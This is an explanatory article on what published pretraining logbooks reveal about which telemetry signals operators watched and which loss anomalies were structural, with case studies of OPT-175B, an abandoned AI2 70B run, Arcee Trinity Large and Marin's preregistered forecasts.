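# Public Logbooks of Large Language Model Pretraining Runs: Which Signals Operators Watched and Which Anomalies Were Structural

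## What a pretraining run measures and how it can go wrong

Pretraining is the stage of building a large language model in which the model learns to predict text. It takes most of the computing power that goes into a model and occupies hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks or months. During the run, the training program logs measurements, called telemetry, of how well the model predicts text, how strongly each portion of text affects the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output), and how long each step takes.

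A few teams have published such logs, or the diaries their engineers kept alongside them. These records offer evidence about which logged signals operators used to make decisions, and which anomalies came from a lasting fault in the model, data, code or hardware rather than from passing noise.

Only a handful of runs are documented well enough to show which signals operators watched or which anomalies were structural. Training curves don't show who looked at them, so readers also need the operators' decisions and reasons. To tell a fault from noise, they must also know what happened after someone changed something or chose not to. Developers seldom publish this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which releases its own training logs, says that even developers who release a model's weights rarely release the decisions behind it.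 Engineers do keep such records. When Reflection trained its model Beam, the person on call entered every failure and restart in a shared logbook with the time and the remedy, and later shifts searched it for earlier fixes (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), a practitioner's guide, calls public logbooks the best way to learn how runs fail because they show exactly what happened, though a logbook really shows what its writers believed had happened.

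### The training loop

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The training loss is the average over many positions. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 250,624, or about 12.4. The largest of them finished pretraining with a loss of about 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.38 on the correct token.

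At each step, the program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and works backwards through the model to find the gradient, a vector with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained for 450,000 steps, with 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each batch, or about 34 million tokens.

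The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. Early gradients are erratic, and the optimizer has no past gradients to use in scaling its updates, so operators start with a very small rate and raise it over a warmup period. The K2 Team raised it over 4,500 steps to a peak of 0.00014, starting from one ten-thousandth of that value.

The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state from which training can resume. Both Reflection and the K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. If a machine fails, the program reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. The K2 Team treats these automatic restarts as routine and reserves the word "intervention" for a deliberate human change to a run's configuration, data or code. This distinction is useful for any logbook because readers can learn little about the model from a restart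 after a processor fails, whereas an intervention is usually based on someone's theory of what was wrong.

Problems most often appear first in the loss. A loss spike is a sudden rise, which may recover quickly, slowly, partly or not at all. Divergence is a lasting rise from which the run does not recover without intervention. A transient anomaly passes without any change to the run and leaves no measurable effect. A structural anomaly comes from a lasting property of the model, data, code or hardware and tends to recur until somebody changes that property. A single spike can be either kind, and the shape of the loss curve is not enough to determine its cause. If a spike disappears after operators roll back to a checkpoint and skip some data, the cause could have been a bad batch, an interaction between that batch and the model's state at the time, or chance.

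### Gradient norm and update norm

The gradient norm condenses the whole gradient g into one number, its length:

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

Almost every run uses this number to limit the damage from an extreme batch. The rule, known as gradient clipping, comes from *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), a paper on an older kind of network. Choose a threshold c; whenever ‖g‖ reaches or exceeds c, replace g by

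(c / ‖g‖) · g

With c = 1 and a norm of 4, clipping divides every entry of the gradient by 4 and keeps its direction. The paper describes a loss surface with steep walls. Near a wall the gradient is very large, and a step proportional to it would move the parameters far from the region where training had been making progress. To choose the threshold, the paper recommends looking at the average norm over many updates. The K2 Team used a threshold of 1.0 for all six of its models.

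Clipping limits what enters the optimizer, which then rescales it again. The usual optimizer is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from an earlier method called Adam. For each parameter θ with gradient g, it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of its square. At step t it computes:

```
m  ←  β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v  ←  β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
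m′ =  m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v′ =  v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θ  ←  θ − η·( α·m′ / (√v′ + ε) + λ·θ )
```

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how many recent steps the averages effectively cover. The K2 Team's values of 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to roughly the last 10 and 20 steps. Both averages start at zero and would be too small at first, so the third and fourth lines correct them. In the last line, α is the base learning rate, η is a multiplier that follows the schedule (warmup included), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The term λθ is weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter moved this term outside the division by √v′ because, in the older arrangement, parameters with a history of large gradients shrank too little.

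The update norm is the length of the change that this last line makes to the parameters, and it can behave quite differently from the gradient norm. Without weight decay, a parameter with a steady gradient of 1 and a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.000001 both move by about one learning rate per step, because dividing by √v′ cancels the difference. More generally, Kingma and Ba proved in *Adam* (2014) that multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged.

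A sudden jump in a gradient can make the update smaller. Suppose a gradient has long been 1 and is 10 for a single step. With the K2 Team's constants, m becomes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and v becomes 0.95 + 5 = 5.95, whose square root is 2.44. The parameter moves by 1.9 / 2.44 = 0.78 learning rates, down from 1, although the gradient grew tenfold. The update grows when successive gradients become more consistent. Noise that changes sign cancels in m but accumulates in v, so gradients of any size produce smaller steps when they are noisy than when they are consistent.

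The averages can also lag behind the gradients. After a period of small gradients, v is small, and a sudden large gradient can produce a large step before v catches up. An operator who logs only the gradient norm cannot see this lag. Kingma and Ba put the upper limit on a step at (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate when that factor exceeds 1, and at about the learning rate otherwise. The limit is about 3.2 times the learning rate with β₂ = 0.999, the default in Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, and about equal to the learning rate with β₂ = 0.95. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team discussed an earlier model and named lag in these averages, together with aggressive learning-rate schedules, as a frequent source of instability.

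### FP16, BF16 and the loss scale

Training programs do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones and run faster. There are two common 16-bit formats. Each divides its bits between an exponent, which determines the range of sizes it can represent, and a mantissa, which determines how finely it separates neighbouring values. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compare them:

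| | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 5 | 8 |
| Mantissa bits | 10 | 7 |
| Largest value | 65,504 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Smallest normal positive value | about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Next value above 1 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |

Neither format is precise enough to store the parameters themselves. In BF16, adding 0.00014 to a parameter equal to 1 leaves it unchanged, because the result rounds back to 1. Programs therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, apply the updates to it, and make a 16-bit copy for each step's calculations. Narang, Diamos and colleagues report in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) that a speech model trained without the master copy had a relative accuracy loss of 80%.

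FP16 has a further problem of range. Gradients tend to be small, and FP16 turns anything much below 6 × 10⁻⁸ into zero. Narang and colleagues found that one image-detection network diverged for this reason, and that multiplying its gradients by 8 was enough to match the 32-bit result. The multiplier is the loss scale, S. Because the right value differs between networks and changes during training, most programs adjust it as they go. NVIDIA's *Train With Mixed Precision* sets out the procedure, called dynamic loss scaling:

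1. Start with a large S.
2. In each step, compute the loss and multiply it by S. By the chain rule, this multiplies every gradient by S too.
3. Check the gradients for infinities and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation). If there are any, skip the update, lower S and go on to the next batch.
4. Otherwise divide the gradients by S, then clip them and update the parameters. The division has to come before the clipping, or the threshold would apply to inflated values.
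5. After a long enough series of steps without overflow, raise S.

In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.cuda.amp.grad_scaler*, the loss scale S starts at 65,536, halves at each overflow and doubles after 2,000 consecutive steps without one. Even in a healthy run, S repeatedly climbs until it causes an overflow, so an occasional skipped step is normal.

A loss scale S below 1 means that some gradient value was too large for FP16 even without scaling, or was already infinite or undefined. The program halves S when a step overflows, which happens when S times some gradient value exceeds 65,504. The largest gradient value that fits is therefore just under 1 at S = 65,536, about 64 at S = 1,024, and 65,504 at S = 1, where scaling has no effect. S drops below 1 only after a step overflows at S = 1. For comparison, the K2 Team clipped the entire gradient to a maximum length of 1.

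The loss scale S must halve 17 times to fall from 65,536 to 0.5, which means at least 17 skipped updates. Climbing back from 1 to 65,536 takes 16 doublings, or 32,000 steps without an overflow. PyTorch's developers warn in the code that a scale below 1 means something is likely wrong, though the value doesn't show where the fault is. If the overflow happens in the forward pass, before the loss is computed, lowering S can't fix it, and the program keeps skipping steps and halving S. Meta's operators relied on the loss scale when choosing restart points for OPT-175B.

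BF16 removes the need for loss scaling, so logs from BF16 runs usually have no loss scale to consult. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) matched 32-bit results on a range of networks without loss scaling, because BF16 covers the same range as 32-bit numbers. Processors also don't have to synchronize before every update to check whether any of them has overflowed. Qi and colleagues describe BF16 as the de facto standard, but they argue for a return to FP16 in reinforcement learning after pretraining, where FP16's finer resolution matters more.

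### The common signals and their cost

The usual telemetry falls into five groups.

| Group | Typical signals | What recording takes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Training loss, per step | Almost nothing beyond an average across processors |
| Optimizer | Learning rate, gradient norm, update norm, loss scale | Little for the first two; an extra pass over the parameters for the update norm; a pause to read the loss scale |
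| Layer | Activation norms, attention logits, gradient and parameter norms by layer | Many separate numbers to combine across processors |
| Evaluation | Loss on held-out text, benchmark scores | Extra computation, and often a stored checkpoint |
| Hardware | Step time, throughput, memory and network errors | Little, since monitors can run beside the training job |

An activation norm is the size of the vector that a layer outputs. Attention logits are the scores that the model computes between tokens and then converts into attention weights. Unchecked growth in these logits has destabilized some runs.

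Logging the gradient norm takes little extra computation because clipping already requires it. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes the total norm before rescaling the gradients. Reading the loss scale takes longer than you might expect for a single number, because the main processor normally queues work well ahead of the graphics processors (GPUs) and has to wait for them to catch up before it can read a value stored on them.

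Layer signals are the slowest to collect. For Beam, Reflection tracked activation statistics, per-layer norms, and the balance of work among the model's "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. With around 6,000 GPUs, combining these metrics one at a time took about 15 seconds per step. Recording only every hundredth step cut the average to 150 milliseconds per step but lost most of the detail about how the metrics changed over time. Reflection then built a system that packs the metrics together and combines them in bulk. This cut the time to about one second per recorded step, so the team could record every tenth step at an average of 100 milliseconds per step.

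Evaluation and recovery both depend on checkpoints, which are large. A full checkpoint for Beam took 7.7 terabytes. Reflection wrote checkpoints in the background during training, with negligible delay. The K2 Team deleted most older checkpoints and kept roughly one per 5,000 steps for evaluation.

Operators record far more than they act on. Beam had layer metrics, but the alerts Reflection describes for its on-call staff covered failed jobs, loss spikes and gradient spikes. The K2 Team's automatic monitor used only the training loss. Every 30 minutes it checked the last 35 minutes of steps and rolled the run back if ten consecutive losses all exceeded 0.97 and the highest exceeded 1.2. Those thresholds suited one run's range of loss, and the team notes that they need retuning whenever the range shifts.

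## Kinds of public record and what each can prove

The K2 Team published the rule its monitor used, so outsiders know how the monitor worked. Public records of pretraining fall into four kinds, which differ in who writes them and when.

| Record | Writer | When | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw metric log | The training program | During the run, automatically | Decisions, reasons, and who looked at the curves |
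| Chronicle | The engineers running the job | During the run | Routine checks, and whatever colleagues already knew |
| Retrospective | A member of the team | After the run | Dead ends, and doubts that later events settled |
| Technical report | The developer | Around the model's release | Abandoned attempts and most daily events |

BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, published the barest kind of log, *tr11-176B-logs* (2022). It consists of files for TensorBoard, a program that draws training curves. In early July 2022, a bot uploaded new files many times a day and titled every upload "new data". A reader can measure a spike from such files but can't learn what anyone thought of it.

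Other logs include some commentary. Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, posts its charts on Weights & Biases, a service that hosts training metrics. One page, Xu's *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)*, has loss curves for four models and almost no text. Another, *929 MoE*, has dated notes next to the results, which makes it partly a chronicle. Its author created the page on April 9 and last edited it on May 19, so readers can't tell from those dates alone whether a note headed "04-15" still has its April wording.

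Few pretraining runs have a full public logbook. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), which accompanies Bekman and Foreman's guide, listed six in February 2024: BigScience's experiments before BLOOM, BLOOM itself, OPT-175B, GLM-130B, BloombergGPT and IDEFICS-80B, a model that handles images as well as text. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) told the podcast Interconnects that they knew nothing about pretraining when they began their OLMo models, and that the OPT and BLOOM logs gave them hundreds of pages on what can go wrong.

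Marin keeps its log as public GitHub issues and promises to share its mistakes in real time. The easiest place to start reading is Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, which covers only some of that material. A script gathers the entries, someone then curates them by hand, and many end up as a one-line conclusion, such as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it."

Retrospectives depend on the writer's memory and audience. Two accounts of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run differ in tone. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which is partly about the merits of Google's software, says the run never became "a tangle of scripts" despite its restarts and changes of architecture. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls guessing at the settings, doing "much surgery" and finishing the run with difficulty. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who read only the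 first would underestimate how much trouble the run had.

### When a signal counts as watched

A signal that appears only in a log counts as recorded. If an operator remarks on it in a note, somebody looked at it at least once. It counts as watched only if the operators gave it as a reason for a decision, such as rolling back, lowering the learning rate or carrying on, or if they published an alert rule, which shows they decided in advance what the signal would trigger.

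By this standard, the loss on Xu's page is only recorded. *929 MoE* compares routing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads tokens among its experts, across two runs. The comparison shows attention to the signal, but not that it changed anyone's plans. The K2 Team watched its training loss, since the loss triggered rollbacks.

The test undercounts watched signals because people record surprises but seldom record a glance at a normal curve. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) describes looking through many plots by hand before the launch of Marin's largest model, hoping to notice problems he wasn't searching for. He lists faults he found this way, but not the plots that looked fine. The undercount is worse for smoother runs. Hall writes that the 535-billion-parameter run was going "almost boringly well" and that the team hadn't needed a pager system for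 its on-call staff. Most evidence about watched signals therefore comes from runs in trouble, and the record may omit a signal that operators checked every morning and found normal.

The test shows which signals operators relied on, but operators can be wrong to rely on a signal.

### When an anomaly counts as structural

The test for a structural anomaly has two parts. The anomaly must come back after the operators retry, and it must stop when they change one identified thing. What a recurrence means depends on the kind of retry:

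- **Restart from a checkpoint with the same data.** If the anomaly returns at the same step, the likely causes are the data, the saved state of the model or the code. If it doesn't, a passing hardware error becomes more plausible. This works only if restarts are deterministic, so that repeating a step gives the same numbers. The Google post lists deterministic restarts among the things that mattered in practice for Marin 32B.
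- **Skip some data.** If the anomaly returns on different text, the skipped batch was not its only cause.
- **Use a new random seed.** This changes the initial parameters, the order of the data or both. An anomaly that survives it probably comes from the recipe. Few teams can afford to repeat a large run, although Marin has released models with several seeds at its larger test sizes, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.
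- **Change the optimizer.** If the anomaly persists, the old optimizer was not the sole cause, though both optimizers may share a weakness.

Dial reports an experiment that comes close to the ideal. Marin's optimizer used a method called hyperball, which holds the overall size of a weight matrix fixed. The team had applied it to the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, and at first this looked fine. In a small test model they then changed only the embedding's learning rate and tracked the norm of its gradient:

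| Embedding learning rate | Largest spike, relative to the median |
|---|---|
| 1.0 × the original | about 6 times |
| 1.2 × | about 60 times |
| 1.4 × | about 700 times |

The spikes also kept growing during training. Removing the embedding from hyperball fixed the problem. The graded response is unlikely to be chance, and it shows that a recipe can be close to failing while its curves look healthy.

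A clean rerun may prove little, as another of Dial's cases shows. In about one run in ten, the norm of the model's output matrix collapsed at about one step in 10,000. The code was miscalculating a norm whose parts lay on different processors, and the team fixed it by writing the calculation out explicitly. From the curve alone, this would have looked like a transient anomaly. If a fault appears in one run in ten, a single rerun has a 90% chance of being clean with the fault still present. Without a diagnosis, an engineer would need 29 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

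When operators change several things at once, it is harder to tell what caused an anomaly. Suppose they lower the learning rate, skip data and add a normalization layer, and the spikes stop. Any one of these changes, or any combination, could have been responsible, or the spikes could have stopped by chance. The operators may still be right that the anomaly was structural, because it recurred until they acted, but neither they nor later readers can tell which property caused it. Making several changes together is often sensible during an expensive run, since the aim is to save the model.

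### AI2's unpublished 70B run

Teams publish completed runs more readily than abandoned ones. In early 2024 AI2 tried and failed to train a 70-billion-parameter OLMo model, and it did not publish the run. This account comes from Dirk Groeneveld, who led pretraining, in the same Interconnects interview.

The model stalled after roughly 1.3 to 1.4 trillion tokens. Groeneveld's team saw loss spikes that recovered quickly but became more and more frequent, and a gradient norm that grew slowly. Whenever the norm reached 0.4, the run diverged. The team enlarged the batch and adjusted other settings, and each time the model got a little further before the norm returned to 0.4 and the run diverged again. Clipping at the K2 Team's threshold would not have affected a gradient that small.

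The gradient norm counts as a watched signal here because the team later organized its experiments around it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained successfully but showed the same two symptoms, so the team could test a change on it in about 12 hours. They used Amber, a fully documented model from the LLM360 project that had neither symptom, as a reference, and moved between the two recipes one change at a time, or sometimes two, until the curves were smooth.

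The failure looks structural because it recurred under several different interventions. It is less clear which changes fixed it, and Groeneveld said he wanted to undo some of them in OLMo 3 to find out which were necessary. When asked how many tokens the first OLMo had lost to spikes compared with the second, he said this was impossible to estimate because so much else had changed between the two models.

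He also gave a reason to distrust short tests. The first OLMo's initialization (the rule for setting the starting parameters) beat the alternative over 100 to 200 billion tokens, but in a 7-billion-parameter model it caused problems that appeared only at around 2 trillion.

An interview is weak evidence for this. It gives a threshold of 0.4 but no curve showing how sharply the trouble began there, and no dated list of interventions. The transcript is machine-generated and prints "7DB" for both the 70B and the 7B model, so readers must work out from context which one Groeneveld meant. If AI2 had published the logs, anyone could check whether the norm reached the same value each time.

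Releasing many logs does not remove the gap. Marin's *Pre-training under infinite compute* released logs for about 2,000 runs, but notes that the researchers first built their intuitions on many smaller runs done elsewhere. Those earlier runs shaped the choice of what to try, and the released logs do not include them.

### Claims of training without loss spikes

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models from Arcee AI and its partners trained without any loss spikes. The largest has 400 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens. The report shows that model's loss curve without smoothing or sub-sampling, and marks where the developers increased the batch size and switched the data mixture.

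Smoothing a loss curve or plotting only some of its steps can hide a short spike. A common form of smoothing keeps 99% of the previous plotted value and adds 1% of the new one, which shrinks a one-step spike to a hundredth of its height. Plotting every hundredth step misses a one-step spike 99 times out of 100. Dial plots Marin's losses "at every logged step", which includes every training step only if the program logged each one.

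An accurate loss curve of the finished run can still omit problems. Sirovatka and colleagues write that their initial runs of Trinity Large had an unstable router, the component that assigns tokens to experts. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* promises an account of "what broke". Both statements are consistent with the claim of zero spikes, since that claim may refer only to the finished run and a router can be unstable without any visible jump in the loss. But a curve without spikes in the final run doesn't establish that the recipe prevents them.

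To check a claim that a run had no loss spikes, a reader would need a definition of a spike (how high, and for how many steps), the numerical loss at every step, and a list of all restarts and rollbacks and the steps they discarded. If a team rolls back past a spike and plots only the steps it kept, the spike disappears from the curve. A claim of no *irrecoverable* spikes is weaker, because it allows any number of spikes from which the loss recovered.

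Averaging the loss over a batch also hides problems in single documents. Trinity Large eventually used batches of 134,217,728 tokens. If the loss on every token of an 8,192-token document jumped by 10, the batch average would rise by about 0.0006, which is too small to see on a plot.

The report also can't show why the final run was stable, because the developers adopted several safeguards together. They normalized the queries and keys in attention, partly because they used the Muon optimizer and earlier work, including the report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, had found that attention logits grow more under it. They also added gates to the attention output, which earlier work had linked to fewer spikes, and changed how the router balances its load.

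That last change comes with a detailed argument. The standard method gives each expert a bias and, at every step, moves it up by a fixed amount γ if the expert received too few tokens and down by γ if it received too many. The bias can never settle, because even a tiny imbalance triggers a full-sized move. With N experts, the combined move has a length of about γ√N, or 16γ for Trinity Large's 256 experts. Sirovatka and colleagues replaced the fixed move with one proportional to

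tanh(κ · (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄)

where nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average over all experts, and κ is 2. The move now shrinks to zero as the load evens out, and tanh keeps it from exceeding a fixed limit. They added momentum as well, to smooth out noise. In preliminary tests, a version without the limit balanced the load quickly but became unstable later. This supports the need for a limit. They present the link between the fixed-size moves and the original instability as a hypothesis, and they describe the new rule as one of the methods they used to stabilize the run.

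### Forecasts published before the run

Marin has tried a stronger form of record. It preregisters each large run by publishing a forecast of the result, then streams the metrics as the model trains. The team can't quietly drop a run that goes badly or decide afterwards that it had expected the outcome.

In 2026 Marin preregistered a forecast of the final loss for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. The run covered 1 trillion tokens and took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Hall reports that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast. According to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the forecast was 2.252 and the final loss was lower, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.25. An earlier forecast for a dense 25-billion-parameter model had come within 0.2%, using smaller runs that took 300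 times less computation than the predicted run.

A forecast like this tests whether the team understands how its recipe scales. Dial writes that preregistration means something only if the team works on the forecast and picks an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. The forecast is a much weaker test for spikes. One per cent of 2.252 is about 0.023, so a spike that permanently raised the loss by 0.01 could fit inside the margin, and a spike that recovered fully would not affect the final figure. The step-by-step loss curve is the useful evidence for spikes. Dial provides one for this run and one for a later 67-billion-parameter run, and he reports no loss spikes in either.

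Marin's forecast for its 535-billion-parameter model was looser. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, announced a predicted score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The prediction was based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena said the team would keep improving the model during training, so the prediction was a lower bound on performance. The run finished on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, and Dial's loss curve marks an update to the data mixture and a change in how the program distributed experts across processors. With changes like these, a score better than the forecast could reflect either the improvements or a cautious prediction. A worse score would be easier to interpret, since the team had said in advance that its changes should only help.

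## OPT-175B: loss scale, activation norms and manual restarts

OPT-175B is a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained at the end of 2021 to match GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run on 992 NVIDIA A100 GPUs that took about two months and diverged many times. After a divergence, the engineers made a change, usually to the learning rate, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

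In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI promised to release all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook. The logbook has 114 pages, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the run. The account below rests mainly on the OPT paper and on listeners' notes from two retrospective talks by Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, rather than on the logbook's daily entries. Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, wrote up Zhang's talk at a machine-learning workshop in December 2022. Zhang gave a more detailed talk at Stanford on 1 March 2023, which Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, announced as "Trials of developing OPT-175B". The run-by-run settings below come from the Stanford talk.

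*OPT-175B* dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, but Zhang has put it at 56. The extra week is probably an abandoned attempt called run 11. Counting back 56 days from 6 January gives 11 November, close to the mid-November date Zhang gave for the start of run 12, which produced the released model. Either way, the GPUs were doing useful work only 52% to 59% of the time, by *OPT-175B*'s estimate.

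### Ten false starts and run 11

Five engineers had roughly 1,000 GPUs for about three months. They calculated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days if nothing failed, which left about two months to choose the settings and deal with failures.

The OPT-175B team spent the first month on ten false starts. Run 1 used settings from their own laboratory, and run 2 raised the weight decay tenfold, after which the loss levelled off too early. Run 3 moved towards the published settings of GPT-3 and of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's code for training large models, changing the clipping threshold and two constants of the Adam optimizer at the same time. The team then found a bug in the code that split each layer's calculations across several GPUs. Because of the bug and the simultaneous changes, they couldn't tell from run 3 whether the new settings were any good. They fixed the bug by run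 6 and spent the remaining starts adjusting weight decay, warmup and batch size.

The OPT-175B team also found that text processing had added extra escape characters (the backslashes that programs put before special symbols) to the training data. The model had been lowering its loss by learning to predict these characters, so the drop in loss was a poor guide to how well it was learning language.

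Run 11 began in November with corrected data and a learning rate of 0.0003, five times GPT-3's. It became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers made these changes over the next ten restarts, which they numbered 11.1 to 11.10:

- **11.1 to 11.5.** They cut the learning rate to 0.000075 and lowered the clipping threshold from 2.5 to 1.5. When the gradient norm kept spiking, they lowered the threshold again to 1.0. They also ran the validation loop, which measures loss on held-out text, less often to save time.
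- **11.6.** They skipped every batch whose gradient norm exceeded 1.0. This did not work well.
- **11.7 to 11.9.** They changed weight decay and one of Adam's constants, turned clipping off and then on again, and lowered the learning rate to GPT-3's 0.00006.
- **11.10.** They rearranged a multiplication and replaced the model's activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each layer applies to its intermediate values.

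Run 11.6 discarded the batches with the largest gradients, but it still failed. This is evidence that a few bad batches did not cause the trouble, since discarding them should have helped more than it did. The rule also shows that the gradient norm was a watched signal at this stage, because the program used it to decide which batches to discard.

Both changes in 11.10 targeted numerical overflow. The rearrangement used the identity

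n · (A·B) = (√n · A) · (√n · B)

In exact arithmetic, scaling two vectors before multiplying them gives the same result as scaling their product. This isn't always true in FP16, the 16-bit format the team used. Attention, for example, multiplies two vectors and then scales the result down. If the unscaled product exceeds 65,504, FP16 turns it into infinity, and scaling it afterwards doesn't help. Scaling each vector first keeps the product within range.

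A common formula for GELU, the old activation function, includes x³, which overflows in FP16 once x exceeds about 40. Its replacement, ReLU, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it cannot overflow unless its input already has. Training continued after these changes, but the team couldn't tell whether the model was learning. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered, if either did. Zhang and colleagues still used ReLU in every OPT model, including the smallest, which has 125 million parameters.

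### Run 12

By mid-November the team had no strong evidence that any version of run 11's settings would work. They wanted a trained and evaluated model before the end of the year, and 33 days of computing would use up most of the time left. So they copied GPT-3 and Megatron-LM as closely as they could and removed some extra normalization layers they had added in run 11.

Some settings still differed, including the batch size and the activation function. The peak learning rate was 0.00012, twice GPT-3's. That rate was also high for Meta's own series of models, in which the peak rate otherwise fell as the models grew:

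| Parameters | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 0.00012 |
| 13 billion | 0.00010 |
| 30 billion | 0.00010 |
| 66 billion | 0.00008 |
| 175 billion | 0.00012 |

Hardware and system faults caused most of the first 15 restarts of run 12. At restart 12.16 the team lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, and from 12.17 to 12.34 they had repeated gradient overflows and more hardware failures. A team note from the time describes the week after Thanksgiving as full of overflow errors, with the loss scale hitting its minimum. From 12.35 to 12.41 they tried a different optimizer, without success.

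At 12.42 they went back to AdamW and began a cycle of restarting with a lower learning rate:

| Restart | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 12.42 | Down from 0.00009 to 0.00006, the same as GPT-3's |
| 12.44 | Down to 0.000054 |
| 12.46 | Down to 0.00004 |
| 12.51 | Up to 0.00006, then down to 0.000045 |
| 12.53 | Down to 0.00003 |

The run finished after about 143,000 steps. Huawei's AI chip division, Ascend, compares the settings of several large models in its documentation and describes OPT's learning-rate schedule as "manual decay". The other listed schedules followed a formula.

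### Loss scale, activation norm and the restart rule

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge at the same time as the loss scale collapsed to 0 and the activation norm of the final layer spiked. The program halves the loss scale at each overflow. The activation norm is the length of the 12,288-number vector that the last of the model's 96 layers outputs for each token.

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation and don't say which event caused the others, but FP16 overflow is a plausible explanation. If some activations grow past FP16's limit, they overflow before the program computes the loss. Lowering the loss scale can't fix that, so the scale keeps falling. In this case, the growing activations would be causing the loss scale to collapse.

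A learning rate that is too high could also produce the same three symptoms. It can make the parameters grow, and with them the activations and the loss. FP16 would still overflow at some point, but training would have been unstable in any number format.

The team used the signals to choose where to restart:

1. When the loss diverged, look back through the saved checkpoints.
2. Reject any checkpoint with a loss scale below 1.0.
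3. From the rest, choose one after which the activation norm would trend downwards instead of growing without limit.
4. Restart from it, usually with a lower learning rate.

The loss scale and activation norm count as watched signals because the operators based a documented decision on them. Few public records tie specific signals to a specific action so clearly.

The loss-scale threshold of 1.0 is lenient. After clipping at 0.3, a typical gradient entry in a 175-billion-parameter model is at most about 0.0000007 (0.3 divided by the square root of 175 billion). The loss scale falls below 1 only if a gradient value exceeds 65,504, roughly 90 billion times that size. The rule therefore excluded checkpoints where the calculation had already broken down, but it would have accepted one where the scale had dropped from 65,536 to 2 and was still falling.

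The activation norm covers some of that gap, because it can rise while the loss scale still looks healthy. But the third step is hard to apply, because a checkpoint alone doesn't show whether the norm will fall after a restart, especially with a new learning rate. The engineers presumably had to restart from a checkpoint, watch the norm, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if it kept climbing, so the rule partly describes which restarts worked.

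The team also watched the loss itself. Zhang said at Stanford that she had spent a lot of the day watching the loss curve, because the team hoped to step in before a failure wasted more time.

### Which interventions worked

| Change | Run | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GELU to ReLU, with the rearranged multiplication | 11.10 | Training continued, with doubts about whether the model was learning |
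| Clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 | 12.16 | Helped stability early in training |
| Reset of the loss scale | 12.17–12.34 | Ended some divergences but not others |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in place of AdamW | 12.35–12.41 | Progress soon stalled, and the team went back to AdamW |
| Lower learning rate and an earlier checkpoint | Mainly from 12.42 | The run recovered and continued |
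| Newer version of Megatron | 12 | Lower activation norms and higher throughput |

Lowering the learning rate has the best record, because the team did it repeatedly and the run recovered. The team also partly reversed the change around run 12.51, raising the rate from 0.00004 to 0.00006, but then had to lower it again, eventually to half of GPT-3's. But each restart also went back to an earlier checkpoint, which alone could have ended some of the divergences. Lowering the rate also helps with almost any instability, because smaller steps slow every kind of growth, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

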